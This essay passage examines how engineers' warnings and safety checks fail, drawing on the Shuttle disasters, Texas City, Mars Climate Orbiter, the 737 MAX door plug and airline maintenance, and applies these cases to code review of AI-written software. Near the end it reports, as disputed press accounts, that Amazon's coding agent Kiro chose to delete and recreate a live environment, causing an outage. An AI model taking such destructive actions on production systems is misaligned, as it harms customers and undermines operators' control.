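
Engineers noticed the foam strike the day after launch. They could not see exactly where it had hit the wing or how badly, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Three requests went up by different routes, and two led NASA managers to contact the Defense Department without permission from Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team. Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

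Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. Their request for pictures had gone through the engineering department instead of the usual mission channels, so managers regarded it as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. When the team learned that there would be no pictures, it thought managers had refused its request, although they had mainly been reacting to the other requests.

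A manager at the contractor had told one of the team's leaders that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures. Most members of the team later told the Board that they didn't know what the term meant. They needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was, but had to show it was serious before they could get them. Boisjoly had been in much the same position when he lacked data on the rubber.

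Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-led the team, wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day, a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the request through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data.

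### What the managers heard about the foam

Without pictures, the team relied on Crater, a computer model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests. But those tests had used pieces of debris of at most three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers who used to do it. So an organisation can lose expertise in a tool by moving the work that depends on it.

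The team presented its findings at 7 a.m. on 24 January to so many engineers that some had to stand in the hallway. The slides are now a famous example of bad communication. One slide's title suggested that the test data were conservative, while the enormous difference in size between the foam and the test debris appeared at the bottom.

But the slides cannot explain everything, because Ham's team did not see them at its key meeting an hour later. Instead, a manager named Don McCormack summarised the findings aloud. He did mention that the size of the debris and where it had hit were very uncertain. Ham repeatedly asked him to confirm that the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and he did. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the debris strike.

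The engineers' analysis had also wrongly found no threat to the safety of the flight, though they stressed how uncertain that finding was. Three days later, a manager asked several of them, including Rocha, whether they agreed with it. All of them did, but most still wanted pictures. Managers therefore accepted a reassuring answer and paid too little attention to the doubts that came with it, which is different from overruling engineers who said that Columbia would be lost.

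A software team could easily do the same. An engineer may report that an agent's changes passed every automated check, but that nobody has tested what happens when a reply from the payment provider gets lost. After two managers have relayed the report, only "all checks passed" may be left.

### Were the managers non-technical?

Several of those who overruled the Challenger warning had engineering jobs, although people often blame this kind of failure on "non-technical managers". Lund was in charge of engineering at Thiokol, and Hardy was second in charge of science and engineering at Marshall. Mulloy discussed seal tests and pressurisation rates with the Commission in detail. They understood Boisjoly's warning but disagreed with it, or at least thought he had not shown it was right.

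Lund's case is the most revealing because he presented the recommendation not to launch and helped reverse it the same evening. His training didn't change in half an hour, although he did hear some new arguments. Mason recalled discussion of tests in which O-rings had still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. But the request to change hats was a request to answer as a different kind of employee, and it had nothing to do with the evidence.

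The managers of the Columbia mission also knew about the problem. Ham had looked up NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike, and told her boss in an e-mail that they were "lousy then" and still were. The Board found that she and other senior managers had asked the right question: whether this piece of foam had hit hard enough to cause a burn-through. They had also identified the panels on the wing's leading edge as a critical area, but they didn't follow up.

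Incentives explain some of this. Ham was due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if it decided that foam was a danger. A delay would have threatened the 19 February 2004 deadline for a section of the International Space Station, and NASA headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but the workforce said there was some, and the Board agreed with the workforce. In Challenger's case, Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, but the Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

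How an organisation defines roles can have the same effect without anyone acting selfishly. NASA expected programme managers to weigh safety against cost and schedule, and the programmes paid for the safety staff who checked them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that cost and schedule could therefore influence safety decisions unintentionally, and recommended an independent technical authority.

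Managers also could not judge some things themselves. Ham relied on Calvin Schomburg, a respected expert on the Shuttle's tiles, who saw no danger. But he was not an expert on the wing's leading-edge panels, which are made of a different material, and neither he nor the managers clearly distinguished the two. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be. A manager who used to write software could make Schomburg's mistake, for example by judging a payment system from experience with web pages.

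These causes call for different remedies. If managers don't understand a warning, someone can express the risk in money or invite an engineer they trust to the meeting. Neither will help much if the managers' bonuses depend on the number of merged pull requests, or if they have already decided that engineers must prove that harm will follow.

In the feared sequence, managers fail to act because they cannot judge a warning. Neither Shuttle accident fits this very well. Many of the managers who heard the warnings could understand them, and some of the people with the most power never heard them. Launch managers also make a different kind of decision from managers who set budgets, because they have a few hours or days to decide about one flight. I think the accidents are better evidence that warnings fail for many reasons than that technical ignorance is the main reason.

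Some evidence suggests that expert managers do better. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, found that among leading American hospitals, those run by doctors tended to have higher quality scores. Better hospitals may attract or choose doctors as leaders, so this doesn't show that expertise caused the difference. Hospitals are also very different from software companies. An expert manager can probably ask better questions about an engineer's warning, but may also be more confident in rejecting it, as Hardy did.

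### Warnings that never arrive

Engineers' warnings can also fail to reach anyone with the power to act. After the Challenger teleconference, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle programme, about the weather in the booster recovery area. He didn't mention the argument about the O-rings because he considered it resolved at his own level. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

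O-ring erosion was also missing from NASA's anomaly log, because the booster managers did not classify it as an anomaly. Aldrich also told the Commission that he might have noticed the problem if he had been responsible for the budget for testing new joint designs. But that money passed directly between Marshall and headquarters.

During the Columbia mission, Bob Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated landings with two flat tyres in case heat had damaged the landing gear. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of colleagues, but the most unfavourable only to his managers and a few engineers. The Board criticised him for this, and criticised both him and his managers for not telling the mission managers that they were worried.

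Research on software projects describes a similar reluctance. In *The reluctance to report bad news on troubled software projects*, Smith and Keil (2003) proposed that people must first decide that a problem ought to be reported, and then that they are personally responsible for reporting it. Rocha seems to have decided both and still held back, out of respect for the chain of command. In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) argued that executives cannot rely on staff to report problems accurately, and often ignore bad news when they get it. They also warned that putting a senior executive in charge of a project may make misreporting worse.

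This research mostly concerns projects that are late or over budget, where somebody usually already knows the bad news. Engineers who skim agents' code may know only that they have stopped reading carefully, and saying so means admitting that they approved code they hadn't properly checked. They might reasonably expect to be blamed for any fault that turned up, even if nobody could have read everything in the time available. So a manager who hears no complaints about review can't conclude that it is working.

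### The managers' side

Investigators study the warnings that came before disasters, but rarely the warnings that managers ignored without harm or the launches and products that managers delayed for no good reason. Anyone who reads only accident reports will overestimate how often engineers' warnings come true.

Managers hear far more warnings than they can act on. Mulloy told the Commission that NASA staff dealt with many problems at his level without telling Aldrich. Passing every concern up would soon overwhelm the people at the top of an organisation. Even Boisjoly, who felt "badly defeated" when he left the meeting, said that managers had the right to listen to an engineer and then decide for themselves.

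In another invented example, engineers at a company raise 50 serious warnings a year. Acting on each one costs $150,000, and one of the 50 would otherwise lead to a $5 million failure. Acting on all of them would cost $7.5 million, so a manager who can't tell the warnings apart would spend less by ignoring them all and paying for the failure. That decision would be rational, though it would look terrible in an accident report.

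Engineers also have their own interests. Some may overstate a danger because they prefer tidy code, want a bigger team or fear for their jobs. Reviewers who warn against cutting review may be right, but they are also defending their own work. Engineers can also worry about the wrong thing. According to the Board, the engineers at Langley and other centres who feared an unsafe landing never considered that Columbia might break up during re-entry.

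But a manager can also have a warning checked before deciding whether to act on it. Suppose that for $10,000 an engineer from another team could find out whether a warning was sound. Checking all 50 would cost $500,000, and acting on the one that mattered would bring the total to $650,000, compared with $5 million for ignoring them all. Real checks are less reliable, but even if they caught the dangerous warning only half the time, they would save several times their cost on average.

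By this standard, NASA's worst decision about Columbia was to refuse the pictures. Ham was entitled to doubt that the foam had done serious damage. She also worried that turning the Shuttle to photograph the wing would interrupt its science experiments, and doubted that anything could be done if the pictures showed damage. But the Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or how much they would cost.

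## What happened when other industries cut inspections to save money?

NASA's managers were deciding whether to act on a warning about a single flight. A company that reviews less code changes its everyday practice, and the harm may come years later, after many people have made small adjustments that nobody looked at together. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought many large accidents happen this way. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he used court reports on disasters such as Chernobyl and the Bhopal gas leak to argue that the organisations had gradually moved towards an accident while trying to save money, and that the accidents were not an unlucky coincidence of separate mistakes.

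### Drift towards a boundary nobody can see

In Rasmussen's model, instructions never fully determine how people do a job, so staff have some freedom within the limits of cost, effort and safety. If the work costs too much, the organisation fails financially. If it takes too much effort, staff can't keep up. Past the safety limit, the work is no longer safe.

Managers push practice away from the financial boundary by asking for cheaper ways of working, and staff move away from the workload boundary by finding easier ones. Both pressures tend to push practice towards the safety boundary. People also keep discovering shortcuts because they vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. A safety campaign can push the other way, but only while somebody keeps it going.

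Code reviewers could drift into skimming like this, one busy afternoon at a time, although nobody ever decided to lower the standard.

According to Rasmussen, people often can't see the safety boundary in time to stop, because dangerous systems have several layers of protection. When one layer stops working, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on which shortcuts other people have already taken. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments, each trying to keep costs down, and none could see how the decisions combined.

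Suppose that ten dangerous faults a year enter a company's code, and that it has three independent checks, each of which stops nine faults in ten. One fault gets past all three about once a century. A manager who drops one of the checks would expect a failure about once a decade. But if another team has already let a second check decay, the company should expect one every year. Neither team would notice anything in the first few months. (Real checks are rarely independent, as with the shop's agent, which wrote its tests from the same misunderstanding as its code.)

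Rasmussen thought that large safety margins tend to erode under pressure, and that people who know where the boundary is may work more safely near it. So he wanted organisations to make the boundary visible and let staff practise near it, rather than always stay far from it. His model therefore allows for cutting a check if somebody first finds out how much it contributes to safety.

The model is hard to test because one can say after any accident that practice had drifted too far, and without an accident that it hasn't drifted far enough yet. It also doesn't predict how fast practice will drift. It is more useful for deciding what to look for in a particular case, such as who was saving money or effort and which layers of protection had already stopped working.

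### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City was starting up when liquid overfilled a drum meant to collect releases from the equipment. The liquid shot out of the drum's stack like a geyser, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated (CSB, 2025). The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP had acquired the Texas City refinery in 1999 when it merged with the oil company Amoco. Soon afterwards, BP's group chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across its refineries, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* names him as John Browne and reports that much of the plant was already in disrepair. The cuts reduced the number of operators, the training budget and the training staff, and weakened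 equipment maintenance. In late 2004, refinery executives set a "challenge" to cut the 2005 budget by another 25%.

BP weakened several protections at once rather than abolishing one particular inspection. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reports that the CSB found executives had not assessed how this would affect safety.

BP's own audits and investigations had already found many of the safety problems behind the Texas City accident, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007). *BP slashed budgets despite safety warnings*, an article by Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, quotes the CSB on a 2004 BP audit of 35 business units, including Texas City. The audit found "widespread tolerance of noncompliance with basic safety rules".

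The explosion came about six years after Browne's order, but Amoco had also cut costs in the 1990s, so the decline may have begun earlier. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting by both companies had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". BP disagreed, and EHS Today's *CSB* reports that its spokesman noted the company's own investigation had not named funding and budget decisions as root causes. BP had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, the two positions don't fully conflict, because a budget cut can make an accident more likely without being the first thing that went wrong on the day.

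The drum itself is the most concrete link between money and the deaths. It dated from the 1950s and vented flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air. The CSB found that cost had blocked attempts to replace it. The drum was dangerous long before Browne's order, so the savings prolonged an existing hazard. But money does not explain everything. All 15 people died in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum. Moving the trailers would presumably have cost little compared with rebuilding part of a refinery.

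Carolyn Merritt, the CSB's chair, said that a company with an ageing plant should not cut safety and maintenance budgets without thoroughly examining how the cuts would affect the risk of a catastrophe.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is a closer parallel to code review, because the fault was in software and a careful reader would have had a good chance of catching it. The spacecraft launched in December 1998, and NASA lost contact with it on 23 September 1999, the day it was supposed to enter orbit around Mars.

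NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how the error worked. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to control its rotation. A program on the ground calculated the push from each firing, and the navigators used the results to work out the spacecraft's path. The specification required metric units, but the program used pounds of force, so the navigation software underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight kept turning the craft, which had a solar panel on only one side. The small errors added up over nine months. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on the first approach, but a later calculation put the altitude at 57 kilometres, below the minimum of about 80 that the craft could have survived.

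Lockheed Martin, which wrote the program, admitted that its engineers had forgotten to check the specification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault*. NASA's investigators treated such mistakes as normal and wanted to know why nobody had caught this one.

The mission was part of "Faster, Better, Cheaper", NASA's 1990s policy of flying more missions on smaller budgets. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, had decades of experience with spacecraft. But to save money, the project's managers chose not to fully involve JPL's technical divisions, according to the board's second report, NASA (2000). JPL also barely oversaw Lockheed Martin's work on the spacecraft's subsystems. As far as the board could tell, nobody had tested the thruster program from end to end. One navigator and a team leader handled the orbiter's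 navigation while their team ran three missions at once.

Responsibility for the shortage of money is less clear. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) found that the orbiter and its sister mission, the Mars Polar Lander, together cost about $190 million. An earlier lander, Mars Pathfinder, had cost about $200 million by itself. The assessment team judged the pair underfunded by at least 30%, partly because Lockheed Martin had bid aggressively. JPL's managers thought NASA headquarters would not allow any increase, so they described the project positively. Headquarters took this as agreement with the budget, and the project's managers did not challenge the cuts.

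The navigators also had a clear warning about the fault itself. In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the program's files, they noticed that the numbers were inconsistent. They discussed the problem by e-mail but did not file the formal report that would have obliged somebody to resolve it. Rasmussen's model predicts this kind of shortcut, since an e-mail takes less effort than a form. The navigators still had more than five months to find the cause. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an extra manoeuvre that could have raised the spacecraft's path, but nobody had prepared for it.

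The investigators were confident that weak checking had let the error through, but they were more cautious about the role of the cuts. NASA's second report says that JPL's experts "could have identified problems", and lists understaffing among the factors that "may have contributed". It puts more weight on undisciplined development and checking than on the shortage of money. A better-funded team could also have forgotten to test the program, though it would have had more people in a position to notice.

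### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries and the pilots landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when the plane left the factory.

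The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how the door plug came to be missing its bolts. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had to open the plug so that a supplier could replace faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required whoever opened it to create a removal record, which would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and called for an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. Somebody closed the plug without the bolts the next evening, and other workers then covered it with insulation and wall panels. The investigators never found out who had opened or closed it.

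A photograph that employees exchanged that evening showed the empty bolt holes. The next day, a quality inspector signed off the job that included the rivet repair. She confirmed that all the recorded steps had signatures, but she was not expected to look at the aircraft, so her approval was not evidence that the bolts were in place. Similarly, a pull request can be approved without comment even though nobody has checked the code.

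Inspection had worked earlier in the same repair. The supplier's mechanic had recorded the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The inspectors could catch a fault when they knew where to look, but nobody knew the plug needed inspecting because no one had recorded its removal.

Boeing had at least ten years of warnings about its instructions for removing parts. It revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and they came up in 16 regulatory compliance cases from 2018 onwards. By the time of the accident they ran to more than 50 pages, with more exceptions than rules about when to create a record. The NTSB observed that people tend to take the easiest course when a procedure is cumbersome, which is very close to Rasmussen's account of how staff avoid effort. Opening a plug was also rare, and the one worker with the relevant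 experience was on leave. Between 2022 and September 2023, Boeing had removal records for plugs on only six aircraft, in a factory that built at least 30 a month.

The blowout happened three and a half months after the missed inspection. The door plug had been gradually moving upwards for 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*, and a routine check before take-off would not have revealed it.

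The NTSB's findings do not strongly support the common view that this accident resulted from cutting inspections to save money. The NTSB attributed it to Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight, and listed ineffective supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a contributing factor. Boeing had lost experienced workers when it slowed production after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, and again during the pandemic. In 2022, to return to its earlier rate of production, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The NTSB criticised Boeing for not assessing the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce. This is evidence that Boeing was growing faster than it could train people, a problem that may be familiar to software firms that give agents to every engineer.

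Boeing also tried to reduce inspections deliberately. In 2019, The Seattle Times reported that the company planned to eliminate hundreds of inspectors' jobs, arguing that better tools and processes made many second checks unnecessary. That plan is much more like a decision to drop human code review than the missed door plug inspection is. But the door plug accident is weak evidence about whether the plan was sound, because Boeing's rules still required the missed inspection.

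### A cut that worked

The airlines themselves provide the best example of cutting safety work without harm. Until the 1960s, they removed and overhauled many aircraft parts at fixed intervals, on the assumption that parts wear out with age. The FAA became worried about one type of engine whose failure rate did not fall, no matter how often airlines overhauled it or what the overhaul included. Airlines and regulators then began to study what scheduled maintenance achieved.

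Two engineers at United Airlines, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, set out the results in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense. For each type of part, engineers calculated how likely a part that had survived to a given age was to fail at that age. If that probability rises sharply after, say, 5,000 hours, it makes sense to overhaul the part shortly before then. If it stays flat, an overhaul achieves nothing, since a freshly overhauled part is as likely to fail as an old one. Nowlan and Heap reported six patterns in how the probability of failure changed with age.

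| How the chance of failure changed with age | Share of part types | Could a fixed age limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| High at first, then steady, then rising sharply | 4% | Possibly |
| Steady, then rising sharply | 2% | Possibly |
| Rising slowly throughout | 5% | Possibly |
| Low when new, then quickly reaching a steady level | 7% | No |
| Steady throughout | 14% | No |
| High at first, then steady | 68% | No |

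Overhauling at a fixed age therefore could not improve reliability for 89% of the part types. In the largest group it could do harm, because each overhaul brought back the high early failure rate of a new part. Suppose that 5% of a type of pump fail in the first 1,000 hours after an overhaul, and 2% in every 1,000 hours after that. A pump that has passed its first 1,000 hours has about a 6% chance of failing over the next 3,000 hours if mechanics leave it alone, and about a 9% chance if they overhaul it.

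Airlines cut a great deal of maintenance work. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the programme for the later DC-10 scheduled them for seven. United spent over 4 million hours of labour on major structural inspections of the DC-8 before it could extend the interval between them to 20,000 flying hours, but only 66,000 hours to reach the same interval with the larger Boeing 747. Some of this difference presumably came from better design, but Nowlan and Heap reported that the savings had not made aircraft less reliable.

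Besides measuring failure rates, the engineers asked what would happen if a part failed in flight and whether it gave warning signs a mechanic could look for. If it did, they replaced the overhaul with an inspection of the part's condition. They also extended intervals gradually and examined the oldest parts in service before each further extension, so a mistake would show up in a few parts before it affected the whole fleet.

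Airlines kept regular checks for functions whose failure nobody would notice in normal use. A broken fire detector, for example, causes no trouble until there is a fire, so it has to be tested. Latent software defects also go unnoticed in normal use, as the missing bolts did. If a part's failure could bring down the aircraft, airlines relied on the manufacturer's tests, because they couldn't wait for failures to happen and provide statistics. They replaced the part well before the age at which it might fail.

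A software company could ask the same questions about reviewing each kind of change: how often do reviewers catch something that other checks miss, how much damage would a missed fault do, and would anyone notice the damage early? It might well find that reviewing routine documentation updates achieves as little as overhauling a part that doesn't wear out. But it has to find this out before it cuts review, and the CSB criticized BP's executives for not doing so before they made their cuts.

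### What accidents can't tell us

Accident reports can make engineers' warnings look more reliable than they are. They also give a skewed picture of cuts, because nobody investigates a refinery that cut its maintenance budget and ran safely for the next twenty years. Rasmussen's evidence has the same limitation, because he studied organisations where something had already gone badly wrong.

When an accident follows budget cuts, it is hard to tell whether the cuts caused it. Suppose that 90 out of 100 refineries cut their budgets during a decade, and that the cuts had no effect on safety. About nine in ten of the refineries that then had an accident would still have cut their budgets, and investigators would probably find memos from staff who had objected. To learn whether cuts cause accidents, one would have to compare accident rates at refineries that made cuts and refineries that didn't.

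Warnings are also less impressive when we count all the places that received them. BP's 2004 audit found widespread tolerance of rule-breaking across 35 business units, and one of them had an explosion the following year. The audit's warning was justified, but managers could not have used it to tell which unit was in the most danger. Likewise, the FAA and Boeing knew of earlier cases where workers hadn't created removal records, but we don't know how many of those aircraft left the factory with something missing.

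NASA's assessment of its Mars programme compared three failed missions with three successful ones, which makes it better evidence than a study of failures alone. The failed missions all had too little margin in time, money or weight, inexperienced managers and too little help from senior staff. Two of the successful ones had experienced managers and adequate margins. The third, Deep Space 1, had neither, but senior managers stepped in, and NASA delayed its launch and reduced what it had to do. Pathfinder succeeded as a full "Faster, Better, Cheaper" mission, so the policy did not always lead to failure.

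Six missions is a small sample, though. If three of them share a feature that has no effect on success, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they are exactly the three that failed. Reviewers who know the outcomes and check ten independent features of this kind have about a 40% chance of finding at least one such match. NASA's explanation is more plausible than a random match, since it is easy to see how an understaffed team would miss a navigation error. But the comparison can't separate the effect of money from that of experience, because the failed missions lacked both.

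Even a higher failure rate would not necessarily have made the policy a mistake. If a cheap mission costs half as much as a traditional one and succeeds three times in four, the same money buys 1.5 successes on average, compared with 0.9 from a traditional mission that succeeds nine times in ten. NASA could accept that tradeoff for spacecraft with nobody on board, but BP could not reasonably accept it for people in trailers beside a drum of flammable liquid.

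The three accidents therefore show in detail how weakened checks can let serious faults through, but a software company can't use them to estimate how likely it is to have a similar failure.

### How software differs

Software companies can measure the effect of a cut sooner than airlines could. Airlines had to wait thousands of flying hours for parts to age, whereas a large software firm merges enough changes to learn within months how often unread changes need fixing. But code changes vary more than pumps of the same type do. The agents that write them also improve every few months, so a company would have to keep repeating its measurements.

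Software mistakes are also easier to reverse. In Rasmussen's model, an accident happens when people cross the safety boundary and can't get back. A refinery can't undo an explosion, but a software team can often revert a bad change in minutes, or release a change to 1% of users first and stop if something breaks. This is a good reason to accept less checking for many changes, but not for those that could cause harm a revert can't repair, such as leaked medical records or deleted data without a backup.

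The ability to fix a fault only helps once somebody knows about it. The Mars Climate Orbiter's faulty program ran on computers on Earth, where engineers could have corrected it at any time in the months before the spacecraft arrived, but they didn't find the error until six days after they lost the spacecraft.

The most worrying difference is that a single software fault can spread further. The missing bolts endangered one aircraft, although others from the same factory could have had similar faults. A faulty software update can reach every customer on the same day. Rasmussen warned in 1997 that computer networks let the effects of one decision travel quickly and widely.

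If 1,000 online shops each write their own payment code, with a 1% chance every year of a fault that charges customers twice, about ten shops will be affected each year, and the others will soon hear about it and check their own code. If all 1,000 instead use the same code from one supplier, with the same yearly chance of a fault, the average is still ten affected shops a year, but there is about a 90% chance that a decade passes without a single case. When the fault does occur, it affects all 1,000 shops at once, and the supplier may already have concluded from the years without a fault that it could safely cut its checks.

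## Do failures make the problem visible?

The feared sequence ends with a failure that exposes the damage. Amazon's outages in 2025 and 2026 are the best-known test of whether this happens. Journalists who saw internal documents linked several of the outages to AI tools, but Amazon disputes much of that coverage.

### An agent with too much access

Amazon was cutting staff while it promoted its own AI tools. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the company laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Company leaders urged engineers in November 2025 to use Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, instead of competitors' tools, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn't Good Enough*.

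In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, stopped working. The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours, according to broadcaster WIXX's summary of the story.

Amazon confirmed the interruption but called it brief and blamed user error. It said somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could have happened with any tool or without one. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson added in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* that the region was in mainland China and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

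The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon and the newspaper may both be right about Kiro. Kiro could not have deleted anything with narrower permissions, but an engineer with the permissions it had might have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions. Ordinary code review might have missed the problem, because an agent with access to a running system can change it without opening a pull request. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that serve customers.

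### Two bad days in March

The next outages hit Amazon's shopping site. On 2 March 2026, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages*, which relied on Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents reportedly identified Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the triggers.

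On 5 March, the site lost about 6.3 million orders, more than fifty times as many. According to the same reporting, somebody had deployed a change without using Amazon's formal process for documenting and approving it. The outage lasted nearly six hours, and Amazon publicly attributed it to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Both order counts come from press reports of internal documents, and some of those shoppers presumably bought the same things later.

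NDTV's account links Q only to the smaller outage. The larger outage is better evidence of a missing check, but that check may not have been code review. A company can require one approval to merge a change and another to deploy it, so a colleague may well have read this code before someone deployed it without the second approval.

On 10 March, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that attendance, normally optional, was mandatory this time. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems or customers. The note linked the trend to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI without established safeguards.

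The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, reported that somebody deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg reports that the original traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025. The deletion may have hidden an embarrassing finding or removed a claim that the evidence didn't support, and comparing the two versions can't show which.

### Amazon's reply

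Amazon answered that the meeting was routine and had covered a few unrelated outages from a single week. In the only one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS, and that it had since fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

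This reply conflicts with the briefing note less than it seems. If an engineer asks an AI tool what to do and then types the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted even though the AI didn't write the code. The note also described a trend since the previous summer, while Amazon's denial covers one week. AI-written code could therefore have caused an outage in November without contradicting either statement.

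It is also hard to judge how surprising Amazon's denial should be. Suppose the meeting covered the four serious incidents that the Financial Times reported for that week, and AI-written changes were as likely as any others to cause an outage. If AI wrote half of Amazon's changes, there was about a 6% chance that none of the four incidents would involve AI-written code. If AI wrote only a quarter, the chance was about 32%. The denial might mean that AI-written code was safer than the rest, that Amazon defined it narrowly, or that the week was unusual.

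For a reviewer, the outdated wiki page matters more than who typed the code. A colleague or an AI reviewer that relied on the same page would probably have approved the change. More review would have helped only if the reviewer knew the page was out of date or had another source to check against.

Other writers soon drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported. Futurism reported that Amazon had admitted a link between the outages and poorly implemented AI-generated code, but Amazon had said nearly the opposite in its statement. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary for business leaders, treated the disputed approval rule as fact and recommended that other companies adopt something similar.

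### The 90-day reset

Amazon's managers reacted quickly to the outages. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of retail site technology, announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Tier-1 systems, which can directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing these systems. They also had to use the documentation and approval tool, and an automated system checked changes against the company's central reliability rules. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes Treadwell's promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site, followed by longer-lasting safeguards, some AI agents and others based on fixed rules.

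The best-known part of Amazon's response, a requirement that junior and mid-level engineers get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, is also the most doubtful. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported the requirement, relying on the Financial Times, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

Amazon's denial doesn't contradict the reports of the reset. The reset applied to certain systems, regardless of who or what had written the code, while the rule that Amazon denied applied to certain engineers and their use of AI. The reset suggests only that managers thought checks on critical systems had become too weak, whereas a rule for AI-assisted changes would suggest that they blamed AI.

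The new checks needed people's time, and Amazon had just cut its staff. Several engineers had told the Financial Times that the layoffs left them dealing with more "Sev2s", incidents that need a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon denied that the layoffs had caused more disruptions. One longstanding employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* called the daily workload "untenable". A second reviewer for every change would have added to that workload, though these complaints don't show that tired engineers caused the March outages.

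If the reset began around the date of the meeting, it would have ended in early June. Amazon does not appear to have published which rules it kept. In May, while the reset should still have been running, Amazon gave its engineers access to two more coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Futurism. dpa-AFX's *Amazon Reportedly Cuts Around 1,000 Jobs In Retail, Stores* (2026) reported cuts that included retail engineering operations. Neither decision shows whether two people still review changes to the 335 systems.

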